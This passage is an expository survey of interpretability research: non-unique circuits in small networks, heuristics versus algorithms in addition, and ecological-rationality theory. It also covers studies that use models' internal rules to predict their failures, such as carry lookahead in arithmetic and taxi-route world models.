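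Backup parts can hide the effect of an ablation, and they also cause errors in searches for circuits. If either of two parts can do a job, a search that removes parts one at a time will discard whichever it tests first and keep the other, although the network uses both. The results also depend on the kind of ablation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. It also found that alternative groups of neurons were more common when a language model had low confidence in its answer.

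### Many explanations for one network

In a very small network, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is true, but not both. Another is to check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and accept either.

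Méloux and colleagues ran each part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates. They also chose two algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This makes sense, because XOR has only four possible inputs and so rules out few interpretations. But a larger network that did a more realistic task, distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

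*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a further problem with the second approach, using language models. Suppose a model has to complete "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a pen to". A proposed algorithm might store the name that appears twice in a variable, then choose the other name. Researchers train a map from the model's activations to this variable. They then replace the variable's value with its value from another sentence and check whether the model's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

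Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be as complicated as necessary, any algorithm will fit any network that solves the task. The proof needs fairly mild assumptions, such as every layer keeping all the information about the input. In experiments, they got a perfect fit even for models with random weights, which couldn't do the task, because the complicated map had itself learned the computation that the algorithm was supposed to explain.

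One solution is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model tested, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only after the model had been trained. But networks may store some information in ways that linear maps miss, and Sutter and colleagues cite the number helix as evidence. Another safeguard is to test the map on new inputs. The complicated maps failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the maps' training data.

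Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations of a network may be acceptable if all of them help people predict or control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions. The choice between a heuristic and an algorithm matters when the two explanations make different predictions about new inputs. Two ways of computing XOR agree on all four possible inputs, but a memorised addition table and column addition differ on sums outside the table.

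### Do different circuits mean different methods?

Networks that perform equally well often have different circuits. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of units that carried the answer in each network. A group qualified if copying its activations from another input changed the output to match that input's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

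They also calculated how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a network's internals. Let D be the average amount of information that each experiment gives against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. To keep the risk of wrongly accepting the claim below α, researchers need on average at least

ln(1/α) / D

experiments. With a 5% risk and D = 0.01, that is about 300. If D is zero, no number of experiments is enough. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, the team established 220 of 223 claims about circuits, along with one about how a model refuses requests. This is good evidence that experiments can settle narrow claims, such as whether two attention heads are enough to carry an answer. But those two heads could still be using either a stored table or a general procedure.

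Different circuits may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence, for example by writing D after "A B C D … A B C". They found 75 circuits by searching with groups of tokens that ranged from common to rare. The circuits looked different, even when the search was repeated with the same kind of tokens, but connections found with one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

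A control experiment makes this result more convincing. The team trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. The same tests correctly showed that these were different methods. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits were not interchangeable when they came from different but reasonable analysis choices. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether two circuits do the same thing.

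Sun and Toneva proposed a way to tell whether two models use the same method without first identifying it. They make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the method unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other model. The score is 1 if they can't tell the models apart this way and 0 if they always can.

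They tested this on hand-built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list, and two counted to detect duplicates. The team made 100 variants of each program, all at least 96% accurate. The sorting programs scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, but only 0.01 against the counting programs. On sentences like the one about Anna and Ben, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 when compared with each other and Pythia models scored 0.92, but the score across the two families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

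The same approach could compare a language model with a transformer built to do column addition, although Sun and Toneva did not try this. Their method also depends on knowing which parts of a model lie outside its circuit, so errors in finding circuits would affect their scores.

### Tests that could tell the methods apart

A good explanation should help predict errors. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. The researchers located where the model represented the comparisons with these limits. They then gave it unfamiliar versions of the question, such as ones with typing errors or another currency. They copied the representation from each unfamiliar version into prompts that the model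 had answered correctly and checked whether its output changed as expected. If it did, they predicted that the model had also answered the unfamiliar version correctly.

They used the same method on four other tasks. It distinguished right from wrong answers best in eight of ten tests with changed inputs, and usually did better than the model's own confidence. On ordinary questions from a broad multiple-choice exam, where little of the mechanism was known, it did slightly worse than confidence. This is promising, but the researchers have to run the model on each new question before they can predict whether its answer is right. A harder test would be to use the mechanism to predict which kinds of inputs the model will get wrong before running it on any of them.

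Researchers can also check whether the same parts handle inputs outside the range they studied. They have done this for copying rare and common tokens, and for sums written in words and code. Those experiments changed the form of the input but not its size, and the studies of addition in language models did not test whether the parts used for short numbers also add much longer ones. Finding some of the same parts in longer sums would not settle the question, because a rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5 is useful at any length. Measuring how many new parts the longer sums need would be more informative.

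This leads to a third test, which compares the length of an explanation with the range of inputs it covers. Suppose that a bag of heuristics for addition has 100 rules for pairs of last digits and one size rule for every block of ten possible results. The three methods then need:

| Method | Numbers up to 99 | Numbers up to 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised table | 10,000 entries | 1,000,000 entries |
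| Bag of heuristics | 120 rules | 300 rules |
| Column addition | 100 digit sums and a rule for carrying | The same |

The number of size rules grows with the range, but a short program could generate all of them. A network with exactly this regular set would therefore be close to having an algorithm. The ranges that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B seem less regular, so a description might have to list them one by one.

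Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tried a version of this test on small transformers, each trained on a single task. They translated each network into a program in a language whose operations match those of a transformer, then removed every line they could. They counted the final program as a success only if it gave the same output as the network on at least 90% of inputs up to length 150, though the network was trained only on inputs up to about length 50.

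One network had learned to find the most common character in a string. Its first translation into a program had 16,201,616 lines, but a three-line program was enough. It counts how often each character appears and chooses the one with the highest count. The first translation of a smaller network trained on the same task had 56 lines, and the final version was an equivalent three-line program.

The researchers usually found short programs only for networks that could handle longer inputs than those in training. They found them for all eight algorithmic tasks where a network managed this, and for none of the three where no network did. They also tested networks that had to recognise which symbols may come next under a set of formal rules. They found short programs for 9 of the 14 tasks where a network generalised to longer inputs, and for none of the three where no network did. In the remaining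 five tasks, the translation itself may have failed, so not finding a short program is weak evidence that a network lacks a general method.

The researchers have not tried this on large language models. They doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, but they think one might describe how a model does a particular task. One of the extracted programs continues repeated sequences by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what came next, as language models are known to do.

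## When do simple rules work as well as general procedures?

We can't predict how well a network will handle new inputs just from knowing that it uses heuristics. Othello-GPT's local rules still work after an opening move it never saw in training, but a rule about sums between 91 and 99 doesn't help with four-digit numbers. People also often decide by rules of thumb, and often decide well. According to psychologists' theory of ecological rationality, whether a rule is good depends on the structure of the environment where it is used.

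### Mind and environment

The theory grew out of the work of Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist. Economists in the 1950s commonly assumed that people compare all their options and pick the best. Simon objected that no person or animal has the information or computing power to do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted a concept of rationality that suits agents with limited abilities in the environments where they live. He suggested, for example, that people often satisfice, or take the first option that is good enough.

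Simon also thought that the environment could make decisions easier. He wrote in 1956 that an organism's environments have properties that "permit further simplification of its choice mechanisms" (quoted in Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2022, *Studies in Ecological Rationality*). Someone who studies only the mind therefore can't tell whether a rule is sensible. The encyclopedia draws an analogy to birds: where many insects are on plants and few are in the air, a bird that picks them off leaves will do better than one that catches them in flight.

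In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) describe the mind as an adaptive toolbox, a collection of heuristics that each suit certain tasks. One of these helps a fielder catch a ball that is already high in the air. The fielder watches the ball and adjusts their running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant, and so reaches the landing point without calculating speed, wind or spin. If the ball has only just left the bat, this rule fails and the fielder needs a slightly different one.

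### Take-the-best and tallying

Two of the best-studied heuristics are for deciding which of two things has more of something, such as which of two cities has more people. Both use cues, which here are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. The validity of a cue is

validity = right answers from the cue / all answers from the cue.

A cue predicts which of two cities is larger only when the cities differ on it. If there are 50 pairs in which exactly one city has a team, and that city is the larger one in 45 of them, the cue's validity is 90%.

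Take-the-best has three steps:

1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
3. Choose the option that this cue favours.

Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and chooses the option with more. It gives every cue equal weight, regardless of validity, while take-the-best ignores every cue after the first one that distinguishes the options.

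We can describe some parts of networks in the same terms. In the 50 games of the Othello-GPT case study, the neuron for moves to A4 fired wrongly in seven games and did not fire in six. If it fired correctly in the other 37, it was right in 37 of the 44 games in which it fired, a validity of 84%.

### When the simple rule predicts better

Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of two heuristics, take-the-best and tallying, with multiple regression on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. In one task, the methods had to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, using cues such as writing scores. The researchers fitted each method to part of the data and tested it on the rest. Regression adds up the cues, using the weights that best fit the training data. It fitted the training data better than tallying did, but both heuristics predicted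 the new cases more accurately than regression on average. Take-the-best checked only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods.

Another of their examples concerns shops and airlines that want to know which customers will buy again. Experienced managers simply count a customer as inactive after a fixed period without a purchase, such as nine months. A study compared this rule with a statistical model that estimates how often customers buy and how quickly they drop out. The model used 40 weeks of purchases to set its parameters, and both methods then had to predict who would be active in the next 40 weeks. Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, gives the accuracies:

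| Industry | Managers' rule | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 83% | 75% |
| Airline | 77% | 74% |
| Music | 77% | 77% |

Researchers have also compared take-the-best with a neural network, although a tiny one by today's standards, and with decision trees and methods that look for similar past cases. The task was to pick the larger of two cities. An early study found that the complex methods did better when they trained on more than 40% of the cities, but its test included the training cities, which favoured methods that had fitted them closely. When Brighton repeated the comparison and tested only on new cities, take-the-best did better than all the other methods at every sample size.

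### Bias and variance

It seems strange that a method could gain by ignoring relevant information. The usual explanation divides a method's expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

If a method is trained many times, each time on a different sample from the same environment, its bias is the difference between its average prediction and the truth. Its variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

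A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, so it tends to have low bias. But with few examples it also fits chance patterns, which differ between samples and raise its variance. Suppose a rigid rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 20/n after n examples, while a flexible method has no bias and a variance of 200/n. With 10 examples, the rule's expected squared error is 3² + 2 = 11 and the flexible method's is 20, leaving noise aside. With 100 examples, the rule's error falls only to 9.2, while the flexible method's falls to 2.

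Brighton shows this reversal by comparing two ways to estimate where a burglar in Baltimore County lives from the locations of his burglaries. The simple method averages the locations. The more complex one gives each part of the map a probability that he lives there, using the finding that offenders commit fewer crimes farther from home. With all 15 locations, the complex method is almost exactly right and the simple one misses by about 1.5 km. With fewer than nine, the simple method is closer on average, because its estimate changes much less when locations are missing.

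The formula applies to squared error, so it fits the burglar's address better than a choice between two cities. When answers are just right or wrong, bias and variance no longer combine as a simple sum, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A prediction can vary a lot without changing the choice of city. The general lesson about small samples still holds for such choices.

### Three cues with weights 4, 2 and 1

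In some environments, take-the-best loses no accuracy by ignoring the later cues. Suppose three cues determine an object's value. A "yes" on the first adds 4 points, on the second 2 and on the third 1. If two objects differ on the first cue, the one with "yes" gains 4 points, and the other can gain at most 2 + 1 = 3 from the remaining cues. If they tie on the first cue but differ on the second, the second cue's 2 points outweigh the third's 1. The object with "yes" on the first cue that differs therefore always has the higher total.

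The eight possible objects have totals from 0 to 7, or 000 to 111 in binary. Take-the-best compares them the way we compare any two numbers of equal length, by finding the first digit from the left that differs, so here the heuristic solves the whole task exactly. The general condition, from Gigerenzer and Brighton, is that each weight is at least as large as the sum of the weights after it. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 break this condition because the second and third cues together can outweigh the first.

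Tallying does less well with weights of 4, 2 and 1. It ranks an object with only the second and third cues, which total 3, above an object with only the first, which totals 4. Of the 28 possible pairs of different objects, it ranks 21 correctly and one incorrectly, and has to guess on the other six because both objects have the same number of cues.

Now suppose the environment changes and a "yes" on the first cue subtracts 4 points instead of adding them. Someone who learned the old order still checks this cue first and chooses the object with "yes". This choice is wrong in all 16 pairs that differ on the first cue, because the other cues can add at most 3 points. The remaining 12 pairs are unaffected.

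| Method, with what it learned before the change | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 100% | 43% |
| Weighted sum | 100% | 43% |
| Tallying, guessing when tied | 86% | 50% |

Although the weighted sum uses every cue, it fails exactly as often as take-the-best because its old weights give the same answers. Using more information doesn't protect a method from a reversed cue unless the method can learn that the cue has reversed.

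The example also assumes that people already know the right order of the cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton simulated methods that had to learn the order from examples. In an environment with weights of this kind and uncorrelated cues, take-the-best did worse than a variant that re-ranks the remaining cues after each step. It did better than the variant in another environment, where the cues overlapped heavily. Both results came mainly from differences in how much the learned order varied between samples, rather than from bias.

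### How does a mind choose its rule?

A set of simple rules is useful only to someone who can pick the right one. If that choice takes a complicated calculation, the theory has only moved the difficulty from solving the problem to choosing the rule. Gigerenzer and Brighton admit they are far from a complete answer, but they describe three things that guide the choice.

Memory limits which rules a person can use. Someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players can bet on the familiar name, but cannot compare facts about both. Feedback also matters, since people tend to repeat rules that have worked, and so does the environment. In one experiment, people judged which Swiss cities were larger and which were farther from the centre of the country. Recognising a city's name is a good cue to its size, with a validity of 86%, but almost useless for its distance, at 51%. People's choices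 followed the recognition rule in 89% of cases for size and 54% for distance, so they seem to have sensed when the cue was useful.

Take-the-best also requires hidden work. It checks few cues, but someone must first work out the validity of every cue and put them in order. According to the encyclopedia, critics and defenders disagree about how much effort this takes, and stopping early saves time only if the brain checks cues one after another. A transformer's neurons work in parallel within each layer, so stopping early would not save it time in this way. The network finds its rules during training and doesn't have to repeat that work afterward.

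### Heuristics as extreme priors

Another objection is that heuristics work well, but not because they ignore information. In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with a prior, an assumption about which answers are likely, and adjusts it as data come in. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that Bayesian inference reduces to tallying or take-the-best when certain priors become infinitely strong.

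To derive tallying, Parpart and colleagues started from a form of regression that penalises large cue weights, as weight decay does. In Bayesian terms, a heavier penalty is a stronger prior that the weights are small. They also assumed that the learner already knows which way each cue points. As the penalty grows, the weights all shrink towards zero and the relative differences between them disappear. A choice between two options depends only on the sign of the total, so tiny equal weights give the same answers as counting cues. Take-the-best comes from a different prior, which suppresses information about how cues overlap, combined with a rule that follows the strongest single cue.

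Parpart and colleagues used the same 20 data sets to test a range of methods with moderately strong priors, which fall between ordinary regression and the heuristics. One of these intermediate methods always performed best. On house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 training cases but lost to it after 100. When the methods were given the direction of each cue in advance, regression did better than tallying, so part of tallying's earlier success came from cases in which regression had too few examples to get the directions right.

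Brighton responds to Bayesian arguments in general by saying that a method is optimal only relative to an assumed model of the environment. If nobody knows how banks fail or customers leave, he argues, we can only compare how well different methods predict. This doesn't fully answer Parpart and colleagues, who compared predictions and found methods that predicted better than the heuristics. Their tests show that a better prior exists for each data set, although a learner would still have to find out how strong to make it.

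The proof weakens the claim that less information is better in itself. It is still compatible with the main idea of ecological rationality, that heuristics succeed when their built-in assumptions match the environment, and Parpart and colleagues share this view.

### Does the theory fit neural networks?

Simple rules are most likely to match general procedures when data are scarce and noisy. Large language models train on vast amounts of text, so variance should be a much smaller problem for them, at least on common tasks. Arithmetic also has no noise. The sum 36 + 59 is always 95, and a method that ignored one of the digits would be wrong more often. If networks use heuristics for addition, it is more likely because training finds them easily than because they predict better than column addition would.

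Networks also combine their rules differently from take-the-best, which follows one cue. A transformer adds up the contributions of thousands of neurons, which is closer to tallying or regression. But a sum can give the same answers as take-the-best, as in the example with weights 4, 2 and 1. To know which heuristic a network resembles, we would need to know what makes each neuron fire and how large its contribution is.

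Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, offer a theory for the opposite situation, in which a network has millions of adjustable weights and plenty of data. They argue that such networks succeed by direct fit, which means fitting a huge number of examples and handling each new case by its similarity to past ones, rather than finding the rule behind the data. This works as long as new cases fall among the old ones, in what they call the interpolation zone.

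They illustrate this with a network of about 180,600 weights that learned a sine wave from 10,000 points between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range about as well as the true formula, but failed from −15 to −5 and from 5 to 15. They then trained the same network on 30,000 points from −15 to 15, where the curve was a sine wave in the middle and an arbitrary shape elsewhere. The network learned the whole curve, while the formula for a sine wave would have failed outside the middle. More data widened the range in which the network worked without giving it a general rule.

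Direct fit depends on the environment as much as take-the-best does. Hasson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network trained on correctly labelled images could also label new ones. When the labels were shuffled, it memorised the training set just as well but learned nothing useful for new images. The network design and the images were the same, so the difference came from whether the labels had any structure to learn. Direct fit also needs wide and dense sampling, enough adjustable weights, a suitable training goal and some limit on overfitting.

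The theory describes a bag of heuristics that densely covers the sums in the training range well, but it does not describe all networks. The modular addition network stopped working when researchers removed the directions that carried its trigonometric formula, and some of the small transformers that researchers translated into short programs could handle inputs much longer than those in training. These results conflict with Hasson and colleagues' view that any simple rule inside a network is a by-product that the network does not use to extrapolate. Some networks do learn a procedure that works outside the interpolation zone, though ample data alone does not guarantee it.

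### Networks that learn which heuristic to use

*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a network can learn heuristics from its environment. The team used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one from a few examples. An older Claude model generated the tasks, each of which required choosing between two options described by several attributes.

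Jagadish and colleagues made three collections of about 7,000 tasks and trained a separate network on each. In one, the attributes came in order of importance. In another, every attribute counted in favour of an option. The third had neither restriction. They then measured how unevenly each network weighted the attributes in new tasks, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all weights are equal and rises as one weight dominates.

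| Training tasks | Gini coefficient | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes in order of importance | 0.34 | Rely on one attribute |
| All attributes favourable | 0.07 | Weight all equally |
| No restriction | 0.18 | Weight each differently |

People use the same three strategies when they have the corresponding information. A coefficient of 0.34 is consistent with a strategy that relies on one attribute, since the weights 4, 2 and 1 have a coefficient of only 0.29, and with those weights a single cue always determines the choice.

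Training networks on different environments produced different strategies without anyone designing them, which partly explains what determines the strategy a network uses. But each network was trained on its own collection of tasks, so the result does not show one network switching between the three strategies. Jagadish and colleagues also measured how much each attribute counted, not how the network's circuits computed those weights. A network could reach the same weights through a bag of heuristics or through something close to Bayesian inference.

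The link between ecological rationality and the circuits inside language models is therefore an untested argument. It treats heuristic neurons as cues and assumes that findings about people's rules and small statistical models also apply to these neurons. The argument is useful because it leads to predictions that researchers can check on real language models.

### Three predictions about robustness

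The first prediction is that a heuristic will keep working under a distribution shift that preserves its cue validity. The last-digit rule for 6 and 9, for example, should be just as accurate on longer sums. The A4 neuron is more vulnerable. It would be wrong more often if Othello-GPT were tested on games whose players moved to A4 mainly to capture discs along the edge, even though the rules of the game would be the same.

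Brighton distinguishes shifts that change which inputs occur from shifts that change how inputs relate to outcomes. The second kind is more obviously dangerous, but the first can also lower a cue's validity, as the A4 example shows. Overall validity is also not always enough to predict accuracy. In take-the-best, the second cue decides only when the first one ties, so its contribution to accuracy depends on how often it is right in those cases.

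Heuristics should also fail first where cues conflict. Suppose the weight of the first cue falls from 4 to 2.5 and the others stay at 2 and 1. The right answer then changes for only one of the 28 pairs, the one where the first cue opposes both others. When all the cues agree, the lead is so large that even a big change in the weights doesn't change the answer. Leela's forgotten puzzles fit this pattern, because its bias toward safe moves conflicted with its look-ahead.

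Finally, failures should be rarer when many independent cues support the same answer. Suppose a network takes a majority vote among cues that are each right 70% of the time, and a shift in the data reverses one cue, so that cue is right only 30% of the time.

| Number of cues | Right before the shift | Right after one cue reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 62% |
| 9 | 90% | 85% |

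This protection depends on the cues failing separately. If the shift reversed all nine, accuracy would fall to 10%, lower than with a single reversed cue. A thousand neurons that all respond to the same phrase in a question may therefore offer no more protection than one. To tell how robust a network is, we need to know both how many heuristics it has and which of them depend on the same feature of the input.

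## Do the rules a model uses predict where it fails?

To test whether a model's method explains its failures, researchers have to identify the rule it uses and then change the conditions so that the rule becomes unreliable. Most studies either look inside the network but keep to familiar inputs, or change the inputs but guess the rule from the model's wrong answers. One exception is the study of the small transformer that could not combine facts it had seen only separately, where the model's circuit explained exactly which combinations failed. Studies of addition and of taxi routes are two more exceptions.

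### Shortcuts in older models

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested language models that judged whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that the models treated shared words as a sign of implication, which is usually right in ordinary test questions, so they wrote pairs where it is wrong. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". Models that did well on the standard test got most of these pairs wrong.

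Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2020) defined shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In one of their examples, an image classifier recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, because it relies on the background. These models are long out of date, but researchers still test newer ones under conditions where a shortcut would fail.

### Looking one digit ahead

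Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models, write the answer to a sum one digit at a time, starting from the left. For 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3, so the first digit is 3 or 4, depending on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits add up to 9, so that column carries only if the units column does. The units digits add up to 12, so both columns carry and the answer is 402.

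Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that the models look only one column to the right. If the digits in that column add up to t, and the largest carry that could reach it is c, the column passes on either

⌊t/10⌋ or ⌊(t + c)/10⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. When the two values are equal, the carry is certain. When they differ, the rule has to guess. With two numbers, c is 1, so the rule has to guess only when t is 9.

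The idea came from probing the models just before they wrote the first digit of the answer. The probes identified the units digit less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and did notably better on the tens digit. The researchers then tested the models on five sets of 100 sums. The table shows how often the models got the first digit right.

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
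|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens don't add up to 9 | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Only the units carry | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Only the tens carry | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

The rule correctly predicts which sums are difficult, but it is worse at predicting how often the models fail on them. Guessing at random would give only 50% accuracy, and the models do better than that, so they seem to have some information about the units column too.

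Adding more numbers makes the cue less useful. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be as large as 3, so the next column's digits don't determine the carry out of it when their sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. With six numbers, this happens when the sum ends in 5 or more. If all last digits are about equally common, the cue determines the carry in 90% of cases with two numbers, 70% with four and 50% with six.

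| Numbers added | First digit, predicted | First digit, Gemma | First digit, Mistral | Whole answer, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| 4 | 85% | 91% | 81% | 55% |
| 6 | 75% | 78% | 69% | 5% |

The predictions in the table assume that the model guesses at random whenever the carry is uncertain. Baeumel and colleagues predicted slightly higher figures (97%, 88% and 77%) because they treated every possible column sum as equally likely, although 9 is the most common sum of two digits. With either calculation, the rule predicts the decline in first-digit accuracy fairly well.

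It does not explain why whole answers became so much worse. The units digit never depends on a carry, yet Gemma got it right only 73% of the time when adding four numbers. Something else must also have made long lists harder for the models, and the researchers suggest that too little training on such lists may be one cause.

Llama-3-8B writes three digits as one token, and it made almost no mistakes on the five sets above. With six-digit numbers, it has to write the first three digits of the answer before the last three. It did well when the carry into the first three digits started in the next digit to the right, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the carry started one place further right, as in 111,382 + 111,634. The studies of heuristic neurons left out these longer sums.

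This is one of the few cases in which researchers inferred a rule from a model's activations and then used it to predict errors. But the evidence about the mechanism comes only from probes. Nobody changed the activations to check that the models use the rule. The models were also small and had to answer immediately.

### Taxi routes with detours

For another test, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give directions using taxi rides in Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*). Each ride listed a starting point, a destination and turns such as "north" or "southwest". One model learned from shortest paths and another from random walks. The models never saw a map of Manhattan's roughly 4,600 intersections and 9,800 streets.

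Both models produced valid routes for 99% of new pairs of starting points and destinations, and the model trained on shortest paths found the shortest path in 97% of cases. The researchers then simulated detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one that kept the destination within reach.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, trained on shortest paths | Valid routes, trained on random walks |
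|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-path rides in training averaged about 40 tokens. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of rides that long would contain at least one. Roughly a third of the routes failed, so a single detour was probably enough to make most rides fail.

The researchers also drew the street map that each model's routes implied. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. In another test, they took pairs of routes that had reached the same intersection and were headed for the same destination, and checked whether each model accepted the same continuations after both. The model trained on random walks did so about half the time, and the one trained on shortest paths did so 10%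 of the time. The researchers concluded that the models were far from having learned the true map.

### A good map and a lost taxi

That conclusion was probably wrong for the model trained on random walks. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside this model and found an accurate map. They could tell from the model's activations when the taxi was at a particular intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections they were right at least 90% of the time. They could also recover which intersection each street leads to in 89% of cases.

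To check whether the model uses this map, they changed the taxi's position as represented inside the network. They subtracted the vector for its actual intersection and added the vector for another one, which was also one turn from the destination but required a different turn. In a sample of 200 cases, the model then chose the right turn for the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it 8% of the time when they used vectors for random intersections.

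The model also represents the direction of the destination, and the researchers call this representation a goal compass. Removing it left the turns legal but made it much harder for the taxi to reach distant destinations.

The failures happened because the model stopped tracking the taxi's position correctly. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, where about 240 dimensions hold 90% of the variation, so the vectors for different intersections overlap. This superposition works well while the signal for the current position is strong. If that signal weakens, the signal for another intersection can exceed it and promote a turn that does not exist at the taxi's real position.

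Long rides to distant destinations weakened the signal. The typical training ride began nine turns from its destination, compared with 32 in the test that produced the strange map. In that test, 5.4% of positions came after at least 60 turns with at least 20 still to go, compared with 0.1% in the training distribution. Detours also weakened the signal. A single forced turn was no more disruptive than any other, but many forced turns led to these long rides, which were rare in training.

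Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the vector for the correct intersection after every turn. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3% in the original test. When the model had a 75% chance of being forced into the least likely legal turn, its success rate rose from 63% to 72%. The weak signal therefore causes some of the failures, but not all of them, since more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

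The model trained on shortest paths failed for a different reason. The researchers could reliably identify only 13% of intersections from its activations, but it represented direction fairly well. It seems to have relied on the direction of the destination and on patterns typical of efficient routes. These cues work well as long as the taxi stays on an efficient route. After a detour, the model has to choose among the streets available at an unfamiliar point, and it lacks an adequate map of them.

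So both models made errors on the same test, one because it had no map and the other because it used its map poorly, and the errors alone could not distinguish these causes. The two problems need different fixes. A model without a map needs more varied routes in training, while a model that loses track of its position may mainly need practice on long rides. A smaller network trained on random walks had no better a map, but it completed 77.5% of detour rides because it lost track of its position about a third as often.

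### Testing what a model assumes about new tasks

Detours change the inputs but leave the task the same. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied what happens when a model has to learn a new task from a few examples. Their method, the inductive bias probe, is unlike the probes described so far because it does not read the model's activations. It works as follows for Othello:

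1. Assign every board position a random label, 0 or 1. Different lists of moves that lead to the same position get the same label.
2. Train a copy of the model on 100 lists of moves with their labels.
3. Ask this copy to label other lists of moves.
4. Repeat the process 100 times with new random labels and a fresh copy each time.
5. Check how often two lists of moves get the same label from the same copy.

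A model that relies on board positions should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position. If the lists lead to different positions, their labels should agree no more often than expected by chance. Each of the two scores is 1 for a perfect result and 0 for a model that has learned nothing relevant.

| Transformer | Same position, same label | Different positions, labels independent |
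|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello first | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Not trained on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |

After training on Othello, the transformer chose legal moves 99.9% of the time, but neither score improved. In four other network designs, training on Othello raised the first score and lowered the second.

The researchers then looked at which positions the transformer confused. When two positions differed but allowed the same legal moves, its score for telling them apart was 0.46, compared with 0.63 when the legal moves differed. The transformer therefore seems to rely partly on the set of legal moves, which is all it needs to predict the next move in a random game. That information is not enough when the new task depends on other facts about the board.

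Linear probes can read nearly every square from Othello-GPT's activations, which seems to contradict this result. But a network can represent the squares without treating each complete board as a separate case. A network that represents every square might still give the same label to two boards that differ by a single disc, because 100 examples do not establish that this disc matters. That would lower the second score but would not explain the first, since the same board should get the same label however the players reached it.

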